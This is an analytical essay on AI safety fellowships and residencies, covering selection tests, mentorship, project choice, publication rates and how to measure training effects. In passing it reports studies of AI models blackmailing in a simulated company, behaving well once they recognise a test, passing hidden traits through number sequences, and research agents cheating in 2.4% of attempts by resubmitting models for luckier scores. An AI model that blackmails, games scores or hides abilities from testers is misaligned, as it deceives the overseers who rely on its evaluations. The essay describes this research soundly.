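Coding ability helps everyone here. Across all 16 applicants, the average rating rises from 6 for the weakest coders to 9 for the strongest, and the correlation between coding score and rating is 0.45. The programme sees ratings only for the three people it admitted. The one with a coding score of 3 is rated 11, and the two with a score of 4 are rated 10 and 12, which also average 11. The correlation among these three is therefore zero, although coding score predicts admission with an AUC of 0.86.

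MATS found the same pattern. It arises because the weaker coder got in only through excellent judgement, which makes up for the weaker coding and hides its effect. If the programme concluded that coding didn't matter and chose three people at random from the four with the best judgement, the average rating of those admitted would fall from 11 to 10.5.

The same effect could explain why coding scores correlated negatively with mentors' ratings of fellows' commitment to the mission in all three cohorts (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). MATS may admit less committed applicants only when they are very good programmers, which would produce a negative correlation among fellows even if there were none among applicants. Good programmers may also simply care less about AI safety.

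Range restriction is only a partial defense of the test. The three cohorts combined give a correlation of about −0.09, with a margin of error of roughly 0.14 either way, so the test is at best a weak guide to choosing among people who are already strong. MATS also admitted people without top scores. The average applicant scored 540 out of 600, according to yeedrag, who knew people who had got in with 480 or 500 and others who were rejected with full marks. The test may still be useful for ruling out people who can't program. MATS could find out by admitting a few low scorers at random.

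The coding test also forbids the use of AI, but it is unsupervised and current AI models are good at this sort of task, so the test depends on applicants' honesty.

The rest of the application doesn't predict mentors' ratings precisely either. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines the coding score with education, experience and, for the later two cohorts, reviewers' marks for qualities such as research independence. MATS writes that these features explain less than 25% of the variation in ratings, but its own figures are 8%, 34% and 26%. The higher two are probably inflated, because MATS fitted at least seven features to only 67 and 55 people. In samples that small, seven meaningless features would "explain" more than a tenth of the variation by chance. Range restriction lowers the figures, so it is unclear how well the features would predict ratings across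 all applicants.

Mentors' ratings are imperfect too. Mentors who thought well of a fellow tended to give high marks for everything, from technical skill to knowledge of AI safety, so the marks may largely reflect a general impression. A bad project can also lower a good applicant's marks.

MATS reasonably concludes that it can identify applicants who are unlikely to succeed but is mostly guessing when it ranks the strongest ones. Many rejected applicants would therefore have done about as well as those who got in. This makes people who narrowly missed a place, such as the roughly 63 on the summer 2026 waiting list, a good comparison group for measuring what a fellowship achieves.

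### Whom a mentor picks

At MATS, the mentors make the final choice, and their priorities differ. Those who study the internal workings of models put a lot of weight on mathematics and research skills. Those who work on controlling models that might resist their developers care more about software engineering and soft skills. Pivotal, which runs another independent fellowship, has found that a strong match with a specific mentor often matters more than an applicant's overall background. One MATS mentor sent a work test to yeedrag, who had not applied to that mentor.

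Anthropic also matches its fellows with mentors and holds a research discussion before making an offer, but it is unclear how much say an individual mentor has at that stage. NDTV reported that applicants to the STEM and Conceptual Reasoning fellowships discuss possible projects with potential mentors during selection. Mentors have good reason to want a say in choosing someone they will spend months with, but giving them one also lets a lab's own researchers favour people who share their view of what is worth studying.

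Connections also help. MATS found that a reference from an AI safety organisation predicted selection better than any other type of reference. Such a reference predicted mentors' later ratings only modestly, and most of that relationship disappeared once MATS accounted for the rest of the application. A self-taught programmer can meet every criterion Anthropic publishes and still not know anyone whose name a mentor would recognise. Such connections aren't essential, since yeedrag's referees were a manager at an insurance company and a professor from a project unrelated to safety.

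Repeat applicants to MATS do better than first-time applicants, mostly because they get through the early stages more often. They may have improved in the meantime or learned what the reviewers want. Or perhaps only the more promising ones reapply.

### Whether the filters favour people who are comfortable with labs

If labs mostly admit people who already like them, residencies will do less for independence than one would expect from the number of participants. The selection criteria give some reason for this concern. Anthropic and OpenAI both prefer participants who would consider working for them. Anthropic's Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship requires applicants to have used Claude hands-on in their daily work, which excludes philosophers who avoid it on principle.

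People who strongly object to a lab presumably don't apply to it, and mentors may prefer applicants who seem easy to work with, though both points are inferences. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions asking applicants what they think of the company.

A programme can take applicants' opinions into account. MATS scored how applicants ranked different risks from AI, but MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that these scores added little to predictions of whom mentors would choose. They raised the AUC by about 0.03, and the true gain could be zero. A person's opinion about AI risk is also different from their opinion about Anthropic.

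Weak filters can combine to leave a residency with few critics of the lab, even if the lab rejects no one for being a critic. As an invented example, suppose a third of capable candidates distrust the labs and are half as likely as the others to apply. They would then make up 20% of applicants. If selection also halved their chances, perhaps because they showed less interest in a permanent job, they would make up only 11% of participants.

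There is also good reason to doubt the claim, at least for Anthropic. Anthropic's criterion about catastrophic risk attracts people who think companies like it are building something dangerous. Some want to work at a lab for that reason, without necessarily approving of how the lab behaves.

The labs have a strong but incomplete case for choosing on ability and motivation. Anthropic says it learned from earlier outside collaborations that talented technical people could speed up its safety work whatever their previous experience. Requiring a PhD or published papers would exclude many of them and favour those who could afford years of study. Motivation matters because the placements are short and people with these skills can earn a great deal in other work. A lab that spends more than $100,000 and a senior researcher's time on each participant will also hope that some stay.

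Motivation is much harder to test than programming, however. An applicant who wants a well-paid job at a lab has every reason to claim whichever motivation the lab is looking for, whether worry about catastrophe or excitement about breakthroughs. Wanting to work for one particular company is also different from being able or motivated to make AI safe. Anthropic could stop favouring Fellows Program applicants who want to work there and still hire the fellows it liked. It would lose little, and the programme would be more attractive to people who want to learn from a lab without joining one.

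A lab could test the whole claim fairly cheaply by asking applicants what they think of the company before selecting anyone, then comparing the answers of successful and unsuccessful applicants who had similar test results. A host organisation such as Constellation could keep the answers from the selectors. A second survey at the end of the placement would show whether participants' opinions had changed. Without the first survey, a former fellow's warm feelings about Anthropic are poor evidence of the fellowship's influence, since the fellow may well have had them before it began.

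## How projects are chosen and supervised

A safety fellow's project at Anthropic usually starts as an idea from one of the company's researchers. According to Anthropic's 2025 job advertisement for someone to run the Fellows Program, that person collects researchers' proposals, gets feedback on them and coordinates the selection of the best. Mentors then pitch their ideas to the fellows, who choose one and shape it with the mentor's help. Anthropic's staff have probably dropped some proposals before the fellows hear the pitches.

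Choosing from pitched projects helps newcomers, who tend to pick questions that are far too large or have already been answered. Losing a month to such a question would be a serious setback for a fellow who has only four. But finding a good question is a large part of a researcher's job, and fellows get less practice at it than at answering one. It is unclear how far a fellow can move a project away from the original pitch, or what happens to someone who likes none of the pitches.

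Google's early residents seem to have had more freedom. *The Google Brain Residency Program* (Metz and Liu, 2017) quotes Melody Guan, who had a background in statistics, physics and chemistry but no serious programming experience. She enjoyed choosing her own research topics, which ranged from computer vision and language to theory. Google picked this testimonial for its blog, so it may not be typical, and Guan also had a year, three times as long as an Anthropic fellow gets. Google was training machine-learning researchers in general, so almost any topic served its purpose. Letting residents choose their topics does little for safety research unless they choose safety topics, and Guan listed none.

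At OpenAI, residents join an existing team, and the team largely determines the project. Jackie Hehir, the Residency's manager, matches candidates to teams by their skills and interests and by which teams have room, as she explained at an August 2024 information session that OpenAI (2025) later put online. Candidates talk to their future colleagues before they arrive, but OpenAI tells them little about the work, even after they sign a confidentiality agreement. Hart Andrin, a former hedge-fund researcher who did the Residency and then joined the staff, said he couldn't have picked a team beforehand because he didn't know what any of them did, though he was delighted with the one he got.

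An OpenAI resident begins with a starter project and works closely with a mentor for the first 60 to 90 days. OpenAI then assigns a bigger project, of a kind Hehir called "mission-critical". Candidates can tell her that they care about safety, but they may end up on another team if no safety team has room.

For its Safety Fellowship, OpenAI published priority areas instead of projects. The areas, which range from ethics to "scalable mitigations", are broad enough to cover most safety research, and OpenAI added that there were others. A fellow's choice of project probably depends more on which mentors are available. OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement whether mentors or fellows propose the projects, and the first fellows, who started in September 2026, are still working on theirs.

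Some independent programmes let participants choose a research question before choosing a mentor, as a former Pivotal fellow describes doing in *My reflections on doing a research fellowship*. This gives participants more practice at finding questions, but also makes them more likely to spend the first month on a bad one.

### From a question to a paper

Even a project that a mentor has pitched needs narrowing. The Pivotal fellow, who worked on AI governance, narrowed the project by writing documents that took 15 to 20 minutes to read and sending them to experts in governance and law, with a note on what kind of feedback would help. The fellow then discussed the replies with the mentor at weekly meetings, where they gradually made a messy topic more concrete.

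In technical research, narrowing a question mostly means finding something to count. "Would an AI model turn against the company that uses it?" is too vague to test, but the fellows who ran Anthropic's blackmail experiment could count harmful acts in a simulated company. This covers only a small part of the original question, but people who disagree about the answer can look at the same results.

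Andrin illustrated the next stage, building the experiment, with a published OpenAI study called *Let's Verify Step by Step*. He had not worked on it, but thought it representative of what a resident might do in six months. In the study, a language model solves a maths problem one step at a time. The researchers train a second model to judge whether each step is correct, generate many solutions to the same problem, and keep the one the second model rates highest. A resident on such a project would collect the data, train the second model, design the measurements, work out why the results looked wrong, and try again.

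Much of this time goes on things that don't work. Andrin said that software at OpenAI changes so fast that it often breaks, and that a resident can easily be stuck for days or weeks. He advised asking the person who made the change to explain it, asking a language model, or changing the problem to a tractable one. Changing the problem is normal research practice, but in safety research the tractable problem may have little to do with the danger that made the original one worth studying. A good mentor will notice when a fellow has switched to a problem like that.

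Computing budgets also limit what a participant can build. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, a first-hand account of one MATS cohort, gives the standard budget as $1,000 per fellow per week, or about $13,000 over three months. The writer and a teammate asked for $3,000 more. A few fellows who ran reinforcement learning experiments spent over $40,000 each over the three months, and MATS doubled the weekly budget for the next cohort. Anthropic's $15,000 a month would have covered that spending, so its fellows can attempt some projects that would need special permission elsewhere.

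Checking a result means looking for more ordinary explanations of it. In the owl experiment, number sequences passed on a preference for owls only between models with the same base model. This is evidence against the obvious explanation that the numbers contained a hidden reference to owls, since any sufficiently capable model should have been able to pick that up. A careful experimenter would also train a comparison model on numbers from a model with no preference for owls, in case the second model had preferred owls all along.

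The participant's write-up has to claim no more than the experiment supports. The blackmail study, for instance, can't show how often models would resort to blackmail in a real company, and readers easily miss this. OpenAI's residents present their work at the end and also halfway through, when there is still time to fix any mistakes colleagues spot.

### Skills that evaluation research needs

All empirical research needs these skills, but evaluation research depends on checking more than most. A mistake in a new training method will probably come to light when someone else tries the method and gets poor results, but a flawed safety test may pass a dangerous model without anyone noticing until people are using it.

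Some of the skill is ordinary statistics. Suppose one model resorts to blackmail in 6 of 100 simulated runs and its successor does so in 12 of 100. If both models were equally likely to blackmail, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance more than one time in ten. With 60 and 120 cases in 1,000 runs each, such a gap would appear by chance less than once in 100,000 times.

A test that finds no bad behavior needs even more careful interpretation. A model that blackmails in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of showing no blackmail in 300 runs, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. A researcher who sees none in 300 runs therefore can't confidently rule out a rate of 1%. At that rate, a million similar situations would lead to about 10,000 cases of blackmail.

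Statistics can't fix a badly designed test, however. A model may behave well because it recognises that the scenario is artificial. It may fail a test of dangerous ability only because the researcher gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools. Researchers often use another model to grade thousands of transcripts, and they need to read a sample themselves to check how well it grades.

People can learn several of these skills on projects that have nothing to do with safety. Anthropic's STEM fellows, for instance, design tests on which it is hard for a model to score well without doing the intended task. In its advertisement for the 2026 pilot, Anthropic also wanted them to look systematically for cases where a model is confidently wrong. Someone who spent three months doing this in chemistry would have a good start in testing for dangerous abilities, though they would still have to learn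 which abilities are dangerous and how a model might hide them.

### Mentors, and what participants say about them

For its first cohort in 2025, Anthropic promised fellows project ideas from their mentors, weekly research meetings and discussion on Slack. OpenAI's mentors are supposed to coach residents and help them avoid dead ends, but not assign daily tasks. Some mentors were once residents themselves, which Hehir thinks helps when a newcomer is anxious about an experiment that hasn't produced the result they hoped for.

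Former participants are mostly enthusiastic. Christine McLeavey, who had spent a year studying alone with online courses before she joined OpenAI's early programmes, told OpenAI that its researchers' mentorship had "a huge influence" on her project, MuseNet. Andrin liked how readily colleagues stopped their own work to help.

The complaints are fewer and milder. Apart from the broken software, there is Hehir's report that residents felt at first that they had never worked so hard. But these sources may have had reason to play down problems, since OpenAI later hired both McLeavey and Andrin, and Hehir was talking to potential applicants. A resident who left without an offer after a quarrel with a mentor would be a much better source on what goes wrong, but would have little reason to speak up.

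Anthropic advertised for a programme lead to help fellows who get stuck on open-ended projects, coach them through "interpersonal or collaboration-related issues", and advise on difficulties between researchers. The advertisement suggests that these problems occur, and is better evidence of them than the testimonials are. It doesn't show that Anthropic has more of them than most programmes, since any programme with this many people will have some.

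Mentors both teach fellows and judge them, which probably causes problems. In 2025, Anthropic's fellowship lasted about two months, with a possible four-month extension that Anthropic said depended on "how well the collaboration is going". A fellow whose experiment failed in week six would have had good reason to hide this from the person best able to help. The two-month limit also encouraged low-risk projects with quick results. The standard placement is now four months, which is an improvement, but fellows who want an extension or a job still need their mentor's good opinion.

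*MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* recommends that newcomers not apply for jobs during the programme, because a good reference from the mentor is worth far more than the time spent on interviews. This is probably right for most people, but it leaves them dependent on one person's opinion when their income stops. Pivotal's arrangement reduces this risk a little. The fellow there had a separate research manager, who monitored time management and the project's general direction, and who could presumably hear about problems with the mentor as well. Labs could easily copy this, and Anthropic may have done so in part, since its programme lead manages some fellows directly.

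### Where safety research ends

A residency can involve safety research or capabilities research, which is work on making AI models better at tasks. Anthropic's Fellows Program now offers both. In 2025, Anthropic said the programme was meant to accelerate safety research and develop research talent. In its 2026 advertisement for the programme's reinforcement learning stream, the company described the aim as fostering talent in AI research and engineering.

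That stream shows how hard the two can be to separate. Several of its possible projects involve building environments, which are sets of automatically scored tasks that a model can practise on. The table lists the five kinds of project Anthropic mentions. The uses are illustrations and don't come from Anthropic.

| Project | Possible use for safety | Possible use for capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for understanding and improving training data | Finding data that teaches a model harmful traits | Finding data that raises test scores |
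| Research on generalisation, or how training carries over to new situations | Predicting whether good behaviour will last outside training | Getting more skill out of fewer examples |
| Environments in the fellow's own field | Little, unless the field is itself about risk | Making Claude better at chemistry or law |
| Environments for safety tasks | Rewarding a model for admitting that it has failed | Little, though customers also prefer honest models |
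| New reinforcement learning algorithms | Stopping models from earning rewards by cheating | Faster and cheaper training |

For three of the five projects, the title doesn't settle the question, because the answer depends on what the fellow measures and who uses the result. One way to check a supposed safety test is to see whether scores on it rise whenever models become more capable in general. For example, a model can improve on a quiz about common misconceptions simply by knowing more, though the quiz might look like a test of honesty. Developers could then report the higher scores as progress on safety without having done any work on it.

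The STEM and Conceptual Reasoning fellowships are easier to classify. Anthropic describes the goal of the STEM programme as an "AI scientist", a system that can plan long investigations and judge experiments. In one of its examples, a materials scientist notices that Claude reasons badly about whether a material will stay in one phase, such as solid or liquid, and builds a supply of practice problems to correct this. Business Today reports that from January 2027, STEM fellows will work in small groups by subject and meet Anthropic's researchers weekly. The Conceptual Reasoning fellows will write tests and environments for problems with no single checkable answer, such as a difficult case in ethics or the costs and benefits of a regulation.

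This second kind of work arguably matters for safety. If governments and companies are going to rely on AI for such judgments, they need to know when it reasons badly, and a wrong answer is harder to catch when nobody can look up the right one. But a model can reason well about regulation and still pursue aims that nobody gave it, and these fellowships don't seem designed to detect that. A test also becomes less useful once a model has been trained on it. Most of this work is therefore capabilities research with some benefits for safety.

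### What this means for an applicant

Someone who applies to Anthropic's Fellows Program to work on safety may be offered other work. Anthropic asks applicants which streams they prefer, but by default considers them for all of them. It looks for people motivated by making AI safe in every stream, including the one on systems performance, so applicants can't tell from the selection criteria what work they would do. All streams shared one application portal in 2026, although Anthropic was working to separate safety and security applications from those for capabilities projects.

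Applicants may also have to accept a place before they know their project. Anthropic planned to match its first fellows with projects and mentors in March 2025, the month they were due to start. The research discussion during selection is therefore the best time to ask which projects are likely and whether a fellow can refuse one.

Constellation supports the fellows who work on safety and security, while Anthropic itself supports those on capabilities projects. Asking which of the two would support a placement would therefore show how Anthropic classifies the project, which may be more informative than the project's description.

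A capabilities placement can be useful to someone who wants to work on safety later. Fellows in the reinforcement learning stream can learn to build environments and find faults in training runs, and safety teams need people who can do both. But they would spend four months making models more capable, and their mentor, reference and project would be in another field. Anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast has a further reason to decline. An offer from an independent programme with a good safety mentor will often be the better choice, even with a smaller computing budget.

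Pay may draw people toward the STEM program instead of the safety fellowship. The STEM pilot paid about $3,800 a week in 2026, almost the same as safety fellows received, but its 2027 round pays much more.

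## What participants have produced and how much the training explains

Anthropic reports that more than 65% of the 200-plus people who have taken part in its fellowship since early 2025 have published work from it, which comes to at least 130 people. In the first cohort, more than 80% produced papers, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. If that cohort had the planned 10 to 15 people, at most two of them finished without a paper.

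Many later fellows have had little time to publish, so the drop from 80% to 65% doesn't show that later fellows were worse. MATS's records show how much difference having less time can make. The table combines figures from MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, which splits most cohorts into two groups.

| MATS cohort | Fellows tracked | Fellows with a publication | Share |
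|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51 | 33 | 65% |
| 6 | 75 | 57 | 76% |
| 7 | 73 | 56 | 77% |
| 8 | 96 | 57 | 59% |
| 9 | 87 | 12 | 14% |

Cohort 6 fellows had about two years to publish and cohort 9 fellows about six months, so the 14% figure is almost no evidence about the quality of cohort 9.

The same delay could explain the whole gap at Anthropic. Suppose 120 of its first 200 fellows have had enough time to publish, and 80% of them (96 people) have done so. If 34 of the other 80 have also published, the overall rate would be 65%.

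The two figures differ in other ways too. The first fellows had six months and current ones have four. "Published work" may also include software or blog posts, which few people would call papers. Anthropic has also become more cautious about the 80%. Its January 2026 advertisement attributed the figure to "our previous cohorts", but a later notice on the University of Chicago's website attributes it to just one earlier cohort. The rate may really have fallen somewhat. To find out, we would need the share of each cohort that had published within a year of starting, which Anthropic doesn't seem to have released.

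After a year, Google's first 27 residents had published over 30 papers at leading venues and had another 18 under review, Metz and Liu reported in 2017. That is more than one published paper per resident, but Google counted papers, not the residents who published them, so a few prolific residents could have written most of them. Most of the papers had, however, passed peer review at the field's main conferences, while an Anthropic fellow's published work may have appeared only on the company's own blog.

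### Three projects and what became of them

Alex Cloud and Minh Le led the owl experiment, which they published with colleagues in 2025 under the name "subliminal learning". The procedure is simple enough for others to repeat. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and discard any reply that contains anything but numbers. They then train a "student", a fresh copy of the same model that is not given the instruction, on about 10,000 of the remaining replies.

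In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on a small open model. The model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about its favourite animal before training and in up to 50.4% afterwards. The effect is real but fragile, because the higher rate fell to about 13% when they removed the standard opening instructions that the model had seen during training.

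The effect also depended on how they trained the student. LoRA, a common and cheap method, leaves a model's original weights W₀ alone and adds a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B and A are thin matrices, the rank r sets how thin they are, and α controls the size of the correction. A block of 4,000 by 4,000 weights contains 16 million numbers, but a rank-8 correction has only 64,000 to train. Nief and colleagues found that traits transferred best at intermediate ranks (8 for cats, 64 for eagles) and not at all when they retrained every weight.

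Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, worked out much of the mechanism. Telling the teacher to love cats shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, and training the student on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. When they cancelled this shift in the teacher but left the instruction in place, almost none of the preference passed on. Their account also explains why traits don't pass between different models, which represent the same idea in different directions. They too saw traits pass on only with LoRA-style training.

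Others have extended the finding. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can pick up both the teacher's trait and related ones, so testing only for the original trait can miss some of the effect. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a variant that needs no teacher-written data because it selects existing examples that a biased model would favour.

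The danger therefore looks narrower than it did in 2025, at least for a lab that retrains all of a model's weights. It is less clear for customers who adapt models through OpenAI's service, where Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains them. The research itself has held up well. Independent groups reproduced the effect, explained it and found its limits within about a year, which doesn't happen with most first papers. It is harder to judge how much of the credit belongs to the fellows, because their mentors included Samuel Marks and Owain Evans, and an author list doesn't show who had the idea.

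Petri is a tool for testing how AI models behave. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, such as an AI financial adviser discovering that its owners will soon make it push risky investments. One AI model, the auditor, fills in the details and plays everyone the adviser deals with. Another, the judge, scores the conversation on 36 scales, such as deception of the user. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a first trial with 111 descriptions and 14 models. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, which produced 555 conversations and 2,775 sets of scores for each model tested. The team also rebuilt an older evaluation in about 15 minutes, after spending more than an afternoon on the original.

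The trial exposed weaknesses in the tool as well as in the models. GPT-5 judged OpenAI's models more leniently than other judges did. Some conversations contained clues that they were tests, such as dates from 2024. Models also sometimes tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, which suggests they were partly playing along with a story.

Petri has nevertheless become a standard tool. Anthropic has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. A later version can run tests with a model's real instructions and software, which makes it harder for the model to recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic has also handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see the results as neutral. This was sensible,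 since competitors have reason to distrust a test that Anthropic controls. Anthropic credits the original work jointly to MATS and its own Fellows Program, without saying what each contributed.

The third project, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), measures whether AI models can tell a good research proposal from a bad one. Baig was a fellow at Anthropic, where Joren and Benton work. The three started with 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellows. They had Claude work out what questions might have prompted the proposals, then write 135 new proposals in answer to 45 such questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

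The researchers often disagreed. Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments that researchers were strongly confident about after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree on these pairs 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and nearly all the other models were close to chance.

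The gap is probably real, but the comparison between people and models is imperfect. The researchers could talk to each other, which the models couldn't do, but by Baig and colleagues' timetable each had only about six minutes per proposal alone and four more for discussion. The 77% is also an estimate from pairs chosen because somebody had a clear opinion. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions and did much worse on the other 18, partly because it gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question.

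TASTE also treats researchers' opinions as the right answer, but a popular proposal may still lead nowhere. *TasteVal* (2026) avoids some of this problem by having people and AI systems run experiments. Its 24 human experts all had the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant, and they couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. Differences in their results should therefore depend mostly on what they chose to try.

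### What fellows would have done anyway

These are good projects, but they don't show that the fellowship made anyone a better researcher. Some fellows would have published without it. At MATS, a score based only on applications ranked a fellow who later published above one who didn't 72% to 78% of the time. MATS warns that these figures are probably optimistic, because it tested the score on the same small groups used to build it. In the two most recent cohorts, the best single predictor was reviewers' rating of the applicant's existing publication record, so some fellows were evidently publishing research before they arrived.

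Nobody can observe what participants would have produced without the training, but comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff can come close to measuring its effect. Suppose a programme scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 80. Applicants who score 80 hardly differ from those who score 79, and chance could have reversed their scores. If 60% of those just above the cutoff publish within two years and 40% of those just below it do, the programme probably caused most of the 20-point difference. Comparing everyone admitted with everyone rejected would exaggerate the effect, because it would include applicants far from the cutoff, who differed more before the programme began.

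Economists call this method regression discontinuity. It works only if nobody can move a favoured applicant over the cutoff and nothing else important changes at the cutoff.

Real admissions are less clear-cut. At MATS, the main cut by score only decides who can apply to mentors. Suppose one in ten people just above this cut becomes a fellow and nobody just below it does. If 33% of the people above and 30% of those below go on to publish, the programme has raised the fellows' chances of publishing by 3 ÷ 0.1 = 30 percentage points. This large effect would be almost impossible to detect, because with 100 people on each side, differences of more than three points would often arise by luck.

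A better comparison is at the second cut, between the last people mentors accepted and the first people on their waiting lists. If each group had 60 people, and 75% of those accepted and 50% of those on the waiting lists published, the difference would be 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17. This would be good evidence that the programme helps, but the size of the effect would remain uncertain. Combining several cohorts would narrow the range.

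Some people on the waiting list get in later, so the comparison has to group applicants by the original decisions. Others will join a different fellowship, in which case the result shows how much better MATS is than the next-best option. That is useful to an applicant, but it isn't what a funder wants to know. MATS's publication tracker covers only its alumni, so somebody would also have to search for rejected applicants' papers just as carefully. The result would apply only to borderline applicants. The strongest applicants might gain less from the training because they already know more, or gain more because they get better projects.

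Anthropic could do all this too, since it rejects far more applicants than it accepts. A lottery among applicants the selectors can't choose between would give even clearer evidence of the training's effect and would cost almost nothing, though some unsuccessful applicants might find it insulting.

Until somebody does this, any estimate of what the money buys is guesswork. The hypothetical calculation below assumes that 100 places cost $12.5 million, based on the direct cost of about $125,000 for an Anthropic fellow, and that 65 of the 100 participants publish. The cost of each additional published researcher is the cost of a place divided by the difference between the publication rates with and without the programme. The rates without it are invented.

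| Participants who would have published anyway | Additional published researchers | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50 | $250,000 |
| 40 | 25 | $500,000 |
| 60 | 5 | $2.5 million |

A programme with the same publication record could therefore be good value for money, or it could be spending a lot to put its name on papers that would have been written anyway. The table also leaves out timing. It shows no gain when a fellowship helps someone publish three years earlier than they otherwise would have, though three years is a long time in this field.

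### Whether papers measure skill

Even a perfect comparison of applicants on either side of the selection cutoff would measure publication, which is only loosely related to skill. A fellow at Anthropic gets a question that staff have already vetted, a mentor who knows what reviewers like and a generous computing budget. An average researcher with this support might well publish more than an excellent one working alone in the evenings. The fellowship would have caused that difference, but the effect might disappear as soon as the fellowship ended. A better sign of lasting skill would be what former fellows publish two or three years later without their old mentors.

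Counting papers also gives trivial work the same weight as important work. Petri has probably been more useful than dozens of ordinary papers. Citations separate the two somewhat better but take years to accumulate, so members of the first group in MATS's cohort 6 average 33 citations, while those in cohort 9 average about two. A programme that advertises its publication rate also has a reason to prefer projects that are sure to produce something publishable. A careful study that finds no effect can be hard to publish even if it teaches a fellow a great deal.

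Programmes could test skill more directly. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that about 394 applicants for summer 2026 took a selection exercise in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. A programme could give fellows one version of such an exercise when they arrive and another when they leave. People who narrowly missed a place could take both versions too, to check whether scores rise with practice alone. Experimental tasks like *TasteVal*'s would be better still, though they take much longer.

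### What AI research agents change

The skills a fellowship teaches are also changing in value. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known problems with small open models, such as deception and agreeing with users who are wrong. The lead author, Chen Yueh-Han, was an Anthropic fellow. For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and checked the score. They then tried again, for up to 48 hours in total.

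The agents were compared with 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had each written a paper on at least one of the problems. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then carried out. The researchers submitted ideas for seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat it. Running five agents for that long, at about $4 an hour each, cost $128, not including the chips. One researcher's full eight hours cost $1,200.

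The contest favored the agents. The humans never saw a score, so they couldn't use one to improve on a first attempt, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and was partly luck. For this reason, Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. But no fellow could make 150 serious attempts in two days, so some of the agents' advantage comes from an ability that makes them useful.

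Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference. This should worry anyone who runs a training programme, because a few years of experience in devising methods may already be worth very little on problems of this kind.

The agents relied on people to define success. Humans chose the ten problems and the tests, and the agents improved the scores. Their methods also worked on a test they had never seen and in conversations run with Petri, so they weren't merely fitted to the original tests. Even so, the agents could improve only what somebody had already found a way to measure. They also cheated in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. Another AI model caught the cheating, so checking for it isn't solely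 a job for humans.

All this partly supports Anthropic's argument for its new senior Residency, that the scarce skill is now choosing what to study. The poor scores on TASTE also support it, as does *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that much of alignment research is hard to check, and that automated work on it could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice. A lab would then wrongly believe that it had made its next model safe. If the paper is right, people who can spot a badly framed question or an untrustworthy result will become more valuable as agents produce more research.

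There is less evidence that people are good at this themselves. The researchers in TASTE barely agreed with each other until they had talked, and agreement wouldn't show that they were right. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues put two AI-written proposals into the meeting that selected projects for Anthropic's fellows. They had picked the two from 40, so the models had human help. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other last, and nobody noticed that an AI had written either of them. The last place is consistent with Anthropic's argument, but the other proposal counts somewhat against it, because it ranked near the middle of a field written by professional researchers, and models have improved since.

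If choosing projects well is the scarce skill, fellows need more practice than they get by picking from their mentors' pitches. Having mentors pitch projects made sense when running experiments was the slow part. Now that agents can do much of that work, fellows could spend their first month proposing and criticising projects, have agents run small trials of several, and then commit to one. More projects would fail, and the publication rate might well drop.

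Anthropic also now has the data to check whether its own researchers choose projects well. It can compare the rankings that selectors gave to proposals for the January 2026 cohort with the results of the projects that fellows took on. If the highly ranked projects did no better than the rest, mentors would have little judgment about projects to teach fellows.

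## Where participants work afterwards

A residency is also a long job trial. According to Anthropic's advertisement, applicants for the October 2025 round of the Anthropic Fellows Program faced a little over eight hours of tests and interviews, including five on a take-home research project. The standard placement is now four months of full-time work, or about 680 hours, so the lab sees a fellow at work for roughly 80 times as long as it sees an applicant.

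The extra time matters because interviews miss much of what makes a researcher worth hiring. At MATS, everything in the application explained at most about a third of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A mentor sees what a fellow does when an experiment has been failing for weeks, and whether the fellow reports a disappointing result honestly. Anthropic told the same applicants that outside collaborations had given its teams "substantial evidence that someone might be a good hire".

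The fixed end date also makes it easier for a lab to take chances on applicants, because if someone turns out to be a poor researcher, the contract ends and nobody has to be dismissed. Jackie Hehir, who manages the OpenAI Residency, said at a 2024 OpenAI information session that the company had taken on professional poker players because they were good at statistics. She called such choices "calculated risks" and said OpenAI regards all hiring as an experiment.

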